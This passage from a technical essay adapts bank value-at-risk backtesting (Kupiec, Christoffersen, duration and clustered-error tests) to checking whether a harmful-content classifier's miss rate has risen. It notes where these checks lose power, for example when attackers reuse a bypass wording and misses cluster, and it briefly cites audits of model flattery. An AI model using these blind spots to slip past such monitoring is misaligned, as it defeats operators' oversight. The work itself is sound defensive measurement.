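One way round this is to count something more common. The Basle Committee noted that banks may also backtest percentiles other than the 99th, where exceptions are more frequent. An operator could likewise set a second, higher threshold, used only for monitoring, that 5% of harmful items scored below at approval, and count how many fall below it now. Most of these would be near misses that the classifier still blocks. Detecting a doubling of their share would take 169 items, instead of the 9,061 needed to detect a doubling of the miss rate. But near misses and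 real misses may not rise together. If an attacker finds a wording that scores close to zero, each use adds one to both counts, and enough extra misses to double a rate of 0.1% would barely change a rate of 5%.

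## The likelihood-ratio test of the miss rate

The exact binomial test needs a fixed validated level, but operators often have only an estimate from an earlier sample. A likelihood-ratio test can account for the level being estimated. The version for a fixed level is the easiest to follow and comes from *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995).

### Kupiec's proportion-of-failures test

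When x of n labelled harmful items are misses, the rate with the highest likelihood is the observed share, p̂ = x ÷ n. Kupiec's test divides the binomial likelihood at p̂ by the likelihood at p0. The factor C(n, x) appears in both and cancels. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio and doubling it gives the test statistic:

LR = 2 × [x × ln(p̂ ÷ p0) + (n − x) × ln((1 − p̂) ÷ (1 − p0))]

In the running example, 5 misses in 250 items are about 2.7 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 1%. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.98, so LR is 1.96. LR is zero when the observed miss rate equals p0 and grows as the observed rate moves away from p0 in either direction.

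The logarithm and the doubling give LR a familiar distribution. Let z be the distance between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − n × p0) ÷ √(n × p0 × (1 − p0))

In large samples, LR is close to z². If the miss rate is still p0, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so z² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A standard normal variable falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of cases, and 1.96² is 3.84, so the usual rule is to signal when LR exceeds 3.84.

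For 250 items and a validated level of 1%, the formula gives the following values. The last column is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all counts whose LR is at least as large as the LR in that row.

| Misses in 250 | LR | P-value from chi-squared | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 38% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 3.56 | 5.9% | 12% |
| 7 | 5.50 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
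| 10 | 12.96 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The approximation is good at ten misses but poor at four. Campbell says an accurate model would, roughly 38% of the time, produce an LR at least as large as the one for four exceptions. The exact figure is 53%, mainly because counts of zero and one are common when the rate is 1% and also have larger LRs than a count of four.

The rule signals at zero misses as well as at seven or more. An unchanged classifier produces no misses in 8.1% of samples and seven or more in 1.4%, so the actual false alarm rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the chi-squared cutoff may be inappropriate in finite samples. Lopez found only small discrepancies in simulated samples of 500 forecasts, but the discrepancy is large with 250 observations and a miss rate of 1%.

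Zero misses also cause a technical problem, because the formula then contains 0 × ln 0. Campbell treats the statistic as undefined there and suggests testing z instead. The usual convention sets 0 × ln 0 to zero. This matches the likelihoods, because a classifier that never misses has a 100% chance of producing no misses, so LR is −2 × ln(0.99²⁵⁰), or 5.03. Not all published tables follow this convention. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* (Nieppola, 2009) reprints Kupiec's table, which accepts any number of exceptions below seven in 255 days, including zero. The formula with the convention would reject zero, at an LR of 5.13.

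A sample with surprisingly few misses might mean that the labellers are overlooking some. That is worth investigating, but it is not a reason to report a rise in the miss rate.

### Testing for a rise only

The one-sided version uses the square root of LR, with a plus sign if the observed rate is above p0 and a minus sign if it is below. This signed root behaves approximately like z, so a 5% test for a rise signals at 1.645 or above. Five misses in 250 give 1.40 and six give 1.89. The test therefore signals at six or more misses, as the exact test does, and has the same false alarm rate of 4.1%. Zero misses give −2.24, so they never cause a signal.

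Using the two-sided rule when only a rise matters reduces power, because it raises the upper cutoff from six to seven. The chance of detecting a doubled rate falls from 38.4% to 23.6%, and the chance of detecting a tripled rate falls from 76.3% to 62.5%.

When the validated level is fixed, the signed root has no advantage over the exact test, and its false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal level. With 940 items, for example, 15 misses give a signed root of 1.69, which is enough for a signal at the 5% level. But an unchanged classifier with a 1% miss rate produces 15 or more misses about 5.5% of the time, so the exact test requires at least 16.

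Lopez calls Kupiec's test uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test with the same sample size and false alarm rate is better at detecting any departure from p0, though strictly this is true only of the one-sided version. So if items are independent and the rate is constant, no other test of the same 250 outcomes will detect a rise more often at the same false alarm rate. An operator who wants more power needs more items or more information about each one.

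### How much power the test has

Kupiec's power figures against a tripled exception rate, 65% with one year of data and roughly 90% with two, depend on the cutoff. Campbell says that the one-year figure is for eight exceptions in 255 days, but the binomial formula gives only 50% at eight. It gives 65% at seven, which is where the table that Nieppola reprints starts to reject. For 510 days the table rejects from 11, and the binomial formula gives 90%. Kupiec's power figures are therefore right for Kupiec's own cutoffs, and Campbell's "eight" looks like a slip. (Campbell also gives eight a false alarm rate of 5%, but an accurate model would reach eight less than 0.5% of the time.)

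These figures are for a rate of 3% every day. Real models tend to be wrong less regularly, and the test then often does worse. In simulations Lopez published in 1998, volatility varied over time and the test had 250 days of data. The test rejected a model that assumed a constant variance, set a third below the true long-run figure, in 52.3% of runs, and historical simulation based on the past 500 days in 23.2%. It rejected a third model, which estimated volatility mostly from recent returns, in 5.1% of runs, hardly more often than it would reject a perfect model. That model's forecasts were close to the truth, which makes its low rejection rate less worrying.

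Campbell compared Kupiec's test, which records only whether a loss exceeded the 1% VaR, with Pearson's Q test, which uses more of the data to try to gain power. The Q test sorts each day's result into one of four bands: the worst 1%, the next 4%, the next 5% and the remaining 90%. For each band, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, and Q is the sum. Over one simulated year, the Q test detected a constant-volatility model in 33.3% of runs, against 25.5% for Kupiec's test. For historical simulation the gain was smaller, from 11.8% to 14.8%. An operator could likewise sort harmful items into bands by classifier score, which would use near misses as well as misses. Campbell's modest gains suggest this would help somewhat but would not replace a larger sample. The Q test can also signal when only the middle of the score range has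 changed, which may have no effect on misses.

### Waiting for the first miss

Kupiec also proposed a test that needs only one failure. Let v be the position of the first miss, so that the classifier catches v − 1 harmful items and then misses one. At a miss rate of p, the probability of this is p × (1 − p)^(v − 1), and the rate with the highest likelihood is 1 ÷ v. The statistic again doubles the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

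LR = 2 × [ln(1 ÷ v) + (v − 1) × ln(1 − 1 ÷ v) − ln(p0) − (v − 1) × ln(1 − p0)]

If the validated miss rate is 1%, LR exceeds 3.84 when the first miss is among the first six items or comes after item 438. A first miss at item 7 gives an LR of 3.59, which is too low for a signal, even though one miss in seven items is a rate of 14%. Nieppola, citing the risk specialist Kevin Dowd, uses the same case to illustrate the test's low power. A classifier whose miss rate has tripled to 3% has only a 16.7% chance of producing a miss within the first six items.

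When the validated level is higher, very few outcomes can lead the test to signal a rise. At 5%, a first miss on the second item gives an LR of only 3.32, so the test can signal a rise only if the first item is a miss.

*Measuring Traded Market Risk*, a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1997, shows both ways in which the test can mislead. It applied Kupiec's two tests to five trading portfolios at an Australian bank. One portfolio had its first exception on day 4, and the first-failure test rejected the model at once. But the portfolio had only 5 exceptions in 653 days, and the proportion test found nothing wrong (LR = 0.8). Another had no exception until day 88, so the first-failure test accepted its model. That portfolio went on to have 36 exceptions in 692 days, with an LR of 105. (The paper says that the first-failure test rejects below 12 days and above 878 at a stated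 rate of 2.5%, but the formula gives those limits for a rate of 0.5%.)

MathWorks' *Overview of VaR Backtesting* notes the test's underlying weakness: it ignores everything after the first exception. The Australian paper reduces this weakness by restarting the clock after each exception. It also suggests using the test for daily monitoring, where several exceptions in quick succession could prompt a review. Similarly, an early first miss gives an operator reason to label more items soon. Once a larger sample is available, a test based on the number of misses makes better use of it.

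### When the validated level is an estimate

All the calculations so far have treated p0 as exact. Suppose instead that it is estimated from 10 misses in 1,000 harmful items at approval, and that the operator now finds 6 misses in 250. Six misses are enough to signal drift if p0 is exactly 1%, but not necessarily if 1% is an estimate.

A two-sample test treats both counts as uncertain. Let Y be the number of misses among N items at approval, and x the number among n items now. The null hypothesis is that both samples have the same unknown miss rate, and the best estimate of that rate pools them: p̄ = (Y + x) ÷ (N + n). The alternative gives each sample its own rate, q̂ = Y ÷ N and p̂ = x ÷ n. The statistic is

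LR = 2 × [Y × ln(q̂ ÷ p̄) + (N − Y) × ln((1 − q̂) ÷ (1 − p̄)) + x × ln(p̂ ÷ p̄) + (n − x) × ln((1 − p̂) ÷ (1 − p̄))]

The alternative has two unknown rates and the null hypothesis has one, so LR again approximately follows chi-squared with one degree of freedom, and the signed root works as before. In the example, the pooled rate is 16 ÷ 1,250, or 1.28%. LR is 2.65 and its signed root is 1.63, just below 1.645. With seven misses in the check, the signed root is 2.01. Allowing for uncertainty in the miss rate at approval therefore raises the cutoff from six misses to seven.

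Ignoring the uncertainty in the approval result causes the largest error when the approval sample is small compared with the later one. Suppose both samples are the same size and the miss rate has not changed. Let σ be the standard deviation of each sample's observed miss rate. An operator who treats the approval rate as exact will report drift when the new rate is more than 1.645σ above it. But both rates vary by chance, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × σ. The operator's cutoff is therefore only 1.645 ÷ √2, or 1.16, standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that 12% of the time, so the test has a false alarm rate of about 12% instead of the intended 5%. Using exact binomial cutoffs makes little difference. With 1,000 items in each sample and a true miss rate of 1%, the false alarm rate is still about 12%.

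For other sample sizes, the divisor is √(1 + n ÷ N), which gives these false alarm rates:

| Size of the approval sample | False alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the later sample | 23% |
| Equal to the later sample | 12% |
| Four times the later sample | 7% |
| Ten times the later sample | 6% |

These rates are averages over all possible approval results. In practice the operator has only one approval result and reuses it in every later check, so its error does not average out. If the classifier's true rate was 1.5% all along and the approval sample showed 1%, each check of 250 items with a cutoff of six has a 17.6% chance of giving a false signal. If the approval sample instead showed a rate above the true one, the test would be slow to detect a real rise.

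The two samples must also be comparable. If the approval items were synthetic prompts and the new ones come from users, the test may signal because live traffic was harder from the first day. To find out whether the miss rate has risen since launch, an operator could label a sample of live traffic from the first weeks and use it as the baseline.

### Small counts in two samples

The chi-squared approximation is particularly unreliable when one sample has no misses. Suppose a classifier passed approval with no misses in 300 items. An operator who took zero as the exact validated rate would have to signal at the first miss, because a rate of zero makes any miss impossible. With the two-sample statistic, however, one miss in 250 new items gives a signed root of 1.26, which is too low for a signal.

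Two misses, however, give 1.78, and the test signals when it should not. If the rate has not changed, each miss was equally likely to be any of the 550 items, and the chance that both would be among the later 250 is 21%. An unchanged classifier with a miss rate of 0.4% would produce no misses at approval and two or more in the check about 8% of the time, which alone puts the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

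The calculation that gave 21% is Fisher's exact test. It treats the total number of misses as fixed and calculates the probability that at least x of them would fall in the later sample by chance. In the earlier example, with 10 misses in 1,000 and then 6 in 250, it gives a p-value of about 8%, compared with 5.2% from the signed root. Both tests would signal if the later sample had 7 misses instead of 6.

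Fay and Hunsberger (2017) call a p-value valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any chosen limit, such as 5%, with at most that probability. This must hold for every miss rate that the two samples might share, because the shared rate is unknown. Fisher's test is valid, and so are unconditional exact tests, which do not take the total number of misses as given. Unconditional tests calculate the p-value at each possible shared rate and report the highest. Fay and Hunsberger (2026) describe software for these tests, including an adjustment by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos. The adjustment searches only the rates within a confidence interval for the shared rate and adds the interval's error probability to the highest p-value found, so that rates the data have practically ruled out no longer inflate the result.

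### Testing against an upper bound

Podkopaev and Ramdas handle an uncertain baseline differently. They calculate an upper confidence bound for the miss rate at approval and a lower confidence bound for the current rate, and raise an alarm only if the lower bound is above the upper bound plus the tolerance. To keep the probability of a false alarm within 5%, they typically allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so its probability cannot exceed the sum of those two chances.

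Their lower bound remains valid however often the operator checks it, so it is looser than necessary for a single planned check. For a single check, an operator can use Clopper–Pearson bounds for the miss rates both at approval and in deployment. With 10 misses in 1,000 at approval, the upper bound is 1.83%. The test then signals at ten misses in 250, the lowest count that a classifier with a 1.83% miss rate would reach no more than 2.5% of the time. The following table compares the three approaches, with a tolerance of zero.

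| Treatment of the approval result | Signals at (misses in 250) | Power if the rate is now 2% | Power if the rate is now 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an exact 1% | 6 or more | 38.4% | 76.3% |
| Two-sample likelihood ratio | 7 or more | 23.6% | 62.5% |
| Separate upper and lower bounds | 10 or more | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The separate bounds lose so much power because they allow for large sampling errors in both samples at once. With two samples of equal size, the normal approximation puts each bound 1.96σ from its observed rate, so the observed rates must differ by 3.92σ before the test signals. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 1.41σ. The test would therefore signal for an unchanged classifier about 0.3% of the time, far below the 5% the operator was willing to accept.

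The choice of bound matters even more. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, but warn that it can be loose when the losses vary little. At a 1% miss rate they vary little, because almost every outcome is a catch. Hoeffding's upper bound for 10 misses in 1,000 is 5.3%, nearly three times the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the operator also used Hoeffding's inequality for the lower bound, the test would not signal until it had counted 35 misses in 250. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that adapt to the variance.

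For a single check of independent items, the two-sample tests are a better choice than separate bounds, with an exact test such as Fisher's when misses are few. Separate bounds are more useful when the operator monitors a loss other than miss or catch, or expects the miss rate to drift during the check, since versions of Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds cover both cases.

More approval data recovers some of the lost power. If the operator had found 100 misses in 10,000 items at approval, the upper bound would be about 1.2% and the cutoff would fall from ten to eight, which would raise the power against a tripled rate from 22.1% to 48%. Labelling ten times as many harmful items may be impossible for a rare harm, but the operator has to do it only once.

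Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that an operator can test against a fixed limit instead of the measured baseline. If the operator accepts any miss rate up to 2%, the calculation no longer uses the approval sample, and the exact binomial test applies again. With 250 items, that test signals at ten misses and detects a rate of 5% about four times in five. A rise from 1% to 1.9% would be within the limit, so the operator has to choose a limit at which the number of missed harmful items would still be tolerable.

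## Misses that come in clusters

The binomial and likelihood-ratio tests use only the number of misses, so five misses in a row give the same result as five scattered over 250 harmful items. If the items were independent, five misses in 250 would be consecutive only about once in 32 million samples. Such a run is strong evidence that something links the items, even though five misses are too few for a signal. It may reveal a weakness that attackers are using now. Links between items also make false alarms more common, as the earlier example of copied prompts showed.

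### Why misses cluster

The simplest cause of clustered misses is reuse. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the classifier will use it again and may share it. Near-duplicates also cause clusters, because a classifier that passes one copy of a reposted threat, or one version of a template that a program fills with different names, will usually pass the others. A new topic produces looser clusters. For example, the classifier might miss 10% of the items that use a new slang term absent from its training data, instead of 1%. Those misses arrive together while the term is popular, even if no two items are alike.

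Banks' exceptions cluster because volatile markets stay volatile for a while. In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) reproduce the records of six large US banks, which had fewer exceptions than their models predicted. A test for too many exceptions would have detected no problem, yet the exceptions appear to cluster over time and across banks.

### Christoffersen's test

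*Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) introduced the standard test for clusters of misses. The test checks whether a miss is more likely right after another miss than after a catch. It is also known as the Markov test because it models the outcomes as a first-order Markov chain, a sequence in which each outcome depends only on the one before it.

The operator goes through the hit sequence and sorts every item after the first by its own outcome and the outcome before it. Suppose the 250 items include five misses in a row, somewhere in the middle. The four transition counts are:

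| Previous item | Next item is a catch | Next item is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | T00 = 243 | T01 = 1 |
| Miss | T10 = 1 | T11 = 4 |

These counts give two miss rates. After a catch the rate is r0 = T01 ÷ (T00 + T01), or 1 in 244. After a miss it is r1 = T11 ÷ (T10 + T11), or 4 in 5. Under the null hypothesis of independence, a single rate applies in both cases, and the best estimate of it is r = 5 ÷ 249. The independence statistic again doubles the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

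LR_ind = 2 × [T00 × ln((1 − r0) ÷ (1 − r)) + T01 × ln(r0 ÷ r) + T10 × ln((1 − r1) ÷ (1 − r)) + T11 × ln(r1 ÷ r)]

For these counts, LR_ind is 31.0, far above the chi-squared cutoff of 3.84. Kupiec's statistic for the same 250 items is 1.96, so the count test passes a sequence that the independence test rejects.

Christoffersen's joint test checks the rate and the independence together. Its null hypothesis is that the miss rate equals p0 after a catch and also after a miss. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, shows that the joint statistic is the sum of the two separate ones:

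LR_joint = LR_coverage + LR_ind

The coverage part is Kupiec's statistic, calculated without the first item, which has no predecessor. Here it is 1.98, so the joint statistic is 33.0. The cutoff is 5.99 because the null hypothesis now fixes two rates. The operator can also compare the two parts to see why the test signaled, which here is almost entirely because of the clustering.

As with Kupiec's test, the chi-squared cutoffs are unreliable when misses are few. With five misses, one adjacent pair gives an LR_ind of only 3.2, and it takes two adjacent pairs to exceed the cutoff. Five misses in random order produce two or more adjacent pairs just 0.2% of the time, so the nominal 5% test almost never gives a false alarm, but it also fails to detect mild clustering. In Pajhede's simulations of 500 independent outcomes at a 1% rate, the joint test rejected 1.1% of sequences instead of 5%.

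Christoffersen and Pelletier use simulation instead of the approximation. They generate 9,999 sequences of independent outcomes at the promised rate, calculate the statistic for each, and take the p-value from the rank of the observed statistic among them. They break ties at random because many sequences produce the same value. This procedure brings the false alarm rate to the chosen level, but a sequence with few misses still contains little information about clustering.

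### How much clustering the tests detect

If the overall rate is correct, a joint test of the rate and independence has less power to detect clustering than a test of independence alone. Campbell gives the example of a 5% value-at-risk (VaR) measure where the probability of an exception is 20% after another exception and 4.2% otherwise, which averages out at 5%. With a year of data, the joint test detects the clustering 50% of the time and the independence test detects it 56% of the time.

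The joint test does better when a model gets both the rate and the timing wrong. Lopez's simulations of the power of Kupiec's test also covered the joint test. They used 1,000 samples, seven inaccurate models and simulated cutoffs.

| Model of the bank's returns | Kupiec's test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variance, a third too low | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Constant variance, correct on average | 21.4% | 25.4% |
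| Constant variance, correct on average, heavier tails | 30.5% | 38.4% |
| Variance estimated mostly from recent returns | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Variance estimated from a longer period | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Correct changes in variance, tails too heavy | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| Historical simulation, past 500 days | 23.2% | 33.1% |

The joint test rejected every model more often, by 1.6 to 9.9 percentage points. One of the largest gains was for historical simulation, which responds slowly to volatility, so its exceptions cluster. The model with overly heavy tails overstated the risk, so its high rejection rates mostly reflect too few exceptions, which would not concern an operator looking for a rise in failures. For the other six models, the joint test missed the problem at least 43% of the time.

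A low failure rate makes clusters much harder to detect. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) measured the power of the joint test on 572 simulated observations. At a 5% exception rate, the test had 84% power when an exception was 20 percentage points more likely after another exception than after a normal day. At a 1% rate, it had strong power only once that difference reached about 50 points. An operator with a 1% miss rate and a similar number of items could therefore pass the test even if a third of misses were immediately followed by another.

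### Clusters with gaps

The Markov test uses only the previous item, so it can fail to detect a cluster in which catches separate the misses. Pajhede's generalised Markov test instead uses whether any of the last k items was a miss. The operator still has four counts and puts them into the same formula. With k = 1, the generalised test is Christoffersen's test.

Christoffersen and Pelletier's duration test uses the wait from one miss to the next, counted in items. If items are independent and the miss rate is 1%, the wait averages 100 items, and the chance that the next item is a miss stays at 1% however long ago the last miss was. Clustering produces too many very short and very long waits. The test models the waits with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter b controls how the chance of a miss changes as the wait grows. The chance is constant if b is 1 and highest soon after the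 last miss if b is below 1.

The likelihood ratio compares the best-fitting value of b with b = 1. The best-fitting value has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for it. The stretches before the first miss and after the last need special treatment, because the operator knows only that each wait lasted at least that long.

The table below shows the results of these tests on two sequences of 250 items. Each sequence has five misses, starting at item 101. The misses are consecutive in one sequence and separated by ten catches each in the other. The usual cutoff is 3.84 in every row.

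| Test of independence | Five misses in a row | Ten catches between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, previous item only | 31.0 | 0.2 |
| Generalised Markov, last 10 items | 19.0 | 2.4 |
| Generalised Markov, last 20 items | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Duration | 14.4 | 1.3 |

Every test detects the consecutive misses, but only the generalised test with k = 20 detects the spaced ones. With k = 10, its window is one item too short. A larger k also weakens the evidence from the consecutive misses. For banks, Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20, which correspond to a week, two weeks and a month of trading. A classifier's traffic has no such natural unit, and trying several values of k increases the chance of a false alarm.

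In realistic simulations, the newer tests can detect inaccurate models much more often than the original. Campbell reports a setting in which the Markov test identified an inaccurate VaR model 28% of the time and the duration test 46%. These figures appear to be Christoffersen and Pelletier's for historical simulation with a 5% VaR and 500 days of data. For a 1% VaR and the same amount of data, the rates were nearly equal, at 24.6% for the Markov test and 25.6% for the duration test. With 1,500 days, they were 32.0% and 53.6%. All of the simulated rates are somewhat overstated, because Christoffersen and Pelletier discarded samples with fewer than two exceptions.

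In similar simulations with 1,000 days, Pajhede's test with k = 10 rejected historical simulation about twice as often as Christoffersen's joint test. But when the exception rate rose from 1% to 3% for the five or ten days after each exception, none of the tests Pajhede compared had more than 50% power with 1,000 observations.

Campbell's main objection applies to all of these tests. Items can depend on one another in countless ways, and each test can reliably find only the kind of dependence its designer specified. If a miss makes another more likely a week later but not the next day, the Markov test cannot detect it. A result below the cutoff is therefore evidence against only one pattern of clustering.

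### When many users' items interleave

A trading day has only one previous day, but a harmful item's previous item could be the last one to arrive on the platform, the last from the same user, or the last with similar wording. On a busy platform, other people's items will usually arrive between an attacker's copies, so the sequence by arrival looks like the spaced one above or has even longer gaps.

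The operator can instead put each user's items in order and count transitions only within users. But if the operator then adds the counts across users, differences in their miss rates can look like clustering. Consider the classifier that misses 0.5% of threats and 3% of frauds. Suppose four in five users send only threats and the rest send only frauds, all users send equally many items, and each user's misses are independent. The users who send frauds account for 60% of the misses, so after a miss the chance that the same user's next item is also a miss is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 2%. After a catch it is about 1%. With enough data, a pooled Markov test will therefore report clustering only because some users send harder items.

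*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) tested price forecasts for many contracts at once. With millions of transitions, the pooled statistic was in the thousands for nearly every forecasting method. For two simple methods, failures were 7 and 11 percentage points more common after a failure, but only because contracts had different failure rates. The paper instead compares the number of adjacent failures with the number expected if each contract's outcomes were shuffled, which keeps each contract's failure rate but removes the order.

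An operator could shuffle each user's outcomes in the same way. Users with one item, or with no misses, would contribute nothing, which may leave little data. The shuffle also assumes that users are independent, which would again be false if several people shared one bypass. The prediction-market paper notes the same weakness for contracts on the same event.

### What clustering does to the count

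An operator who only wants to know whether the miss rate has risen still has to allow for clustering. Suppose the 250 harmful items are 50 groups of five near-identical items, and the classifier either catches or misses a whole group. At an unchanged 1% miss rate, the expected number of misses is still 2.5, but each missed group adds five. The chance of five or more misses is therefore 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, compared with 10.8% for independent items. The chance of ten or more, enough for the Basel Committee's red zone, is 8.9% instead of 0.03%.

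Most groups will share their outcomes only in part. The correlation ρ between two items in a group measures how much they share, from 0 for independent items to 1 for items that always have the same outcome. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives its effect on a count. The variance of a sum is the variance of every item plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A group of m items has m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), so the variance of its number of misses is

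m × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. In the example it is 5, which raises the standard deviation of the total count from 1.6 misses to 3.5.

To find the probability of each miss count, which the variance alone does not give, the operator can use a beta-binomial model. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) applies this model to test questions that come in groups. Each group has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate, and items in the group are missed independently at that rate. The more the groups' rates differ, the higher ρ is. The next table shows the model's results for 50 groups of five. In the last row, all items in a group share one outcome.

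| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Five or more misses, rate still 1% | Ten or more misses, rate still 1% | Cutoff for a 5% test | Power if the rate is now 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.8% | 0.03% | 6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.0% | 0.2% | 7 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 21.5% | 2.3% | 9 | 37% |
| 1 | 5 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 15 | 19% |

The higher cutoffs cost power. With complete sharing, 250 items contain only as much information about the miss rate as 50 independent ones.

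### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to count groups instead of items. In the example, the operator would run an exact binomial test on the 50 groups and signal drift if three or more are missed, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Detecting a doubling from 1% with 80% power takes 905 independent observations, so an operator with groups of five would need 905 groups, or 4,525 items. If items in the same group can have different outcomes, the operator can label one randomly chosen item from each group.

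When misses are counted in groups, the test measures the share of distinct attacks that get through instead of the share of harmful items. A bypass used a thousand times counts once, even though a thousand harmful items reached their targets. An operator should therefore track both figures and must not mix their units. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each. The model's response was worse than a fixed refusal for four prompts. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, but dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 responses would give a misleading 0.24%.

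Another repair keeps all the items but divides their number by the design effect to get an effective sample size. Published measurements from AI evaluation show how large the correction can be:

- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.17, but each prompt appeared about 25 times, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones.
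- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, which left an effective sample of about 130.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

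These correlations were measured in test data, and a classifier's misses in live traffic could be correlated quite differently. Still, the last result suggests that exact copies of an item add little information, even if the classifier's answers are partly random.

The design effect can also mislead when misses are rare. Kaur describes using the effective sample size in a binomial formula as a first-order heuristic. In the example with complete sharing, ten misses is 2.1 corrected standard deviations above the expected count. Under a normal approximation, the chance of a count at least that high is below 2%, but the true chance is 8.9%.

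Unequal group sizes cause a larger error because Kaur's version of the formula uses the mean group size. Suppose 100 of the 250 items are copies of one prompt and the other 150 are unrelated. The mean group size is 1.7, so the formula gives a design effect of at most 1.7. But if all the copies share an outcome, the variance is 41 times that of independent items. The correct formula replaces the mean size with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of items. Attack traffic may well look like this, with one popular bypass and many one-off attempts.

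The beta-binomial model gives better cutoffs than the design effect, but the operator has to estimate ρ. The cutoff in the table ranges from 6 to 15 depending on ρ, and an approval sample of 1,000 items with ten misses contains very little information about how misses cluster. Counting near misses too would provide more events for the estimate, if they cluster the same way misses do.

Other methods do not require a model of the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them, so that misses that occur together increase the standard error. In block resampling, the operator draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many groups as the original, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the miss rate varies. If the groups are unknown,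 the operator can use blocks of consecutive items instead, as long as each block is longer than a typical cluster.

Suppose the classifier misses 2 of the 50 groups, or ten items in total. Resampling single items gives a miss rate of at least 2% in more than 95% of the new samples, which looks like clear evidence of a rise from 1%. Resampling whole groups gives no misses in 13% of the new samples, so the evidence is much weaker.

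Both methods need many groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and puts the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. The problem is worse when misses are rare, because the variation they measure then comes almost entirely from the few groups that contain a miss. If there are no misses, every resample has a miss rate of zero, so the method wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also finds that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail in small samples, and prefers a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model.

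The operator can also avoid much of the clustering by labelling a random sample. Suppose 100,000 harmful items arrive in a quarter, in groups of five, and the operator labels a random 250. For each sampled item, the sample contains on average only 0.01 others from the same group, so the design effect is at most 1.01. Labelling 250 consecutive items could raise it to 5. Random sampling does not remove the effect of a bypass that makes up a large share of the traffic, but in that case the miss rate for the quarter really has risen.

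### How bank supervisors treat correlated defaults

Loan defaults can cluster even when borrowers form no visible groups, because a recession raises every borrower's risk at once. Similarly, a new topic can raise the miss rate for everyone who writes about it. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) correct the binomial test of loan-default models for this clustering in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper. In their model, a borrower defaults if their creditworthiness falls below a threshold. Creditworthiness has one part unique to the borrower and one shared by all borrowers, which represents the state of the economy. The shared part persists over time, so bad years tend to follow bad years.

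Even weak correlation causes many false alarms. When the correlation between borrowers' creditworthiness was 5%, with no persistence over time, the usual binomial test at the 5% level rejected sound models between 10.3% and 36.8% of the time. The rate was lowest for 500 borrowers with a default probability of 0.5% and highest for 10,000 borrowers with a default probability of 5%.

Larger samples made the problem worse. At a default probability of 5%, the assumed correlation in creditworthiness implies a correlation of only about 0.012 between two borrowers' defaults. But the design effect grows with the size of the group, and here the group includes every borrower. The effective sample size can never exceed 1 divided by that correlation, so even 10,000 borrowers in one year provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones. If a whole week's traffic shares a common influence,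 labelling more items from that week will not help much, and the operator needs items from more weeks.

For 200 borrowers and a 5% default probability, the binomial test allows a default rate of up to 7.5%. Correcting for the 5% correlation raises this limit to 10%, and correcting for strong persistence as well raises it to 13.5%. In simulations where Casellina and colleagues knew the correlation and the persistence, correcting for both brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, while correcting for the correlation alone left it as high as 11.9%. The higher limit again reduces power, since the observed default rate would usually stay below 13.5% even if the true rate had doubled to 10%.

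Another test treats each year as one observation. It uses the second-highest default rate over several years, so that a single exceptional year cannot decide the result. For a promised rate of 1%, eight years of data and a 5% correlation, the test rejects the model if the second-highest rate is above 2.27%. An operator could apply the same test to a classifier's weekly or monthly miss rates. But the test assumes that years are independent, and moderate persistence from year to year roughly doubles its false alarm rate, to 11%.

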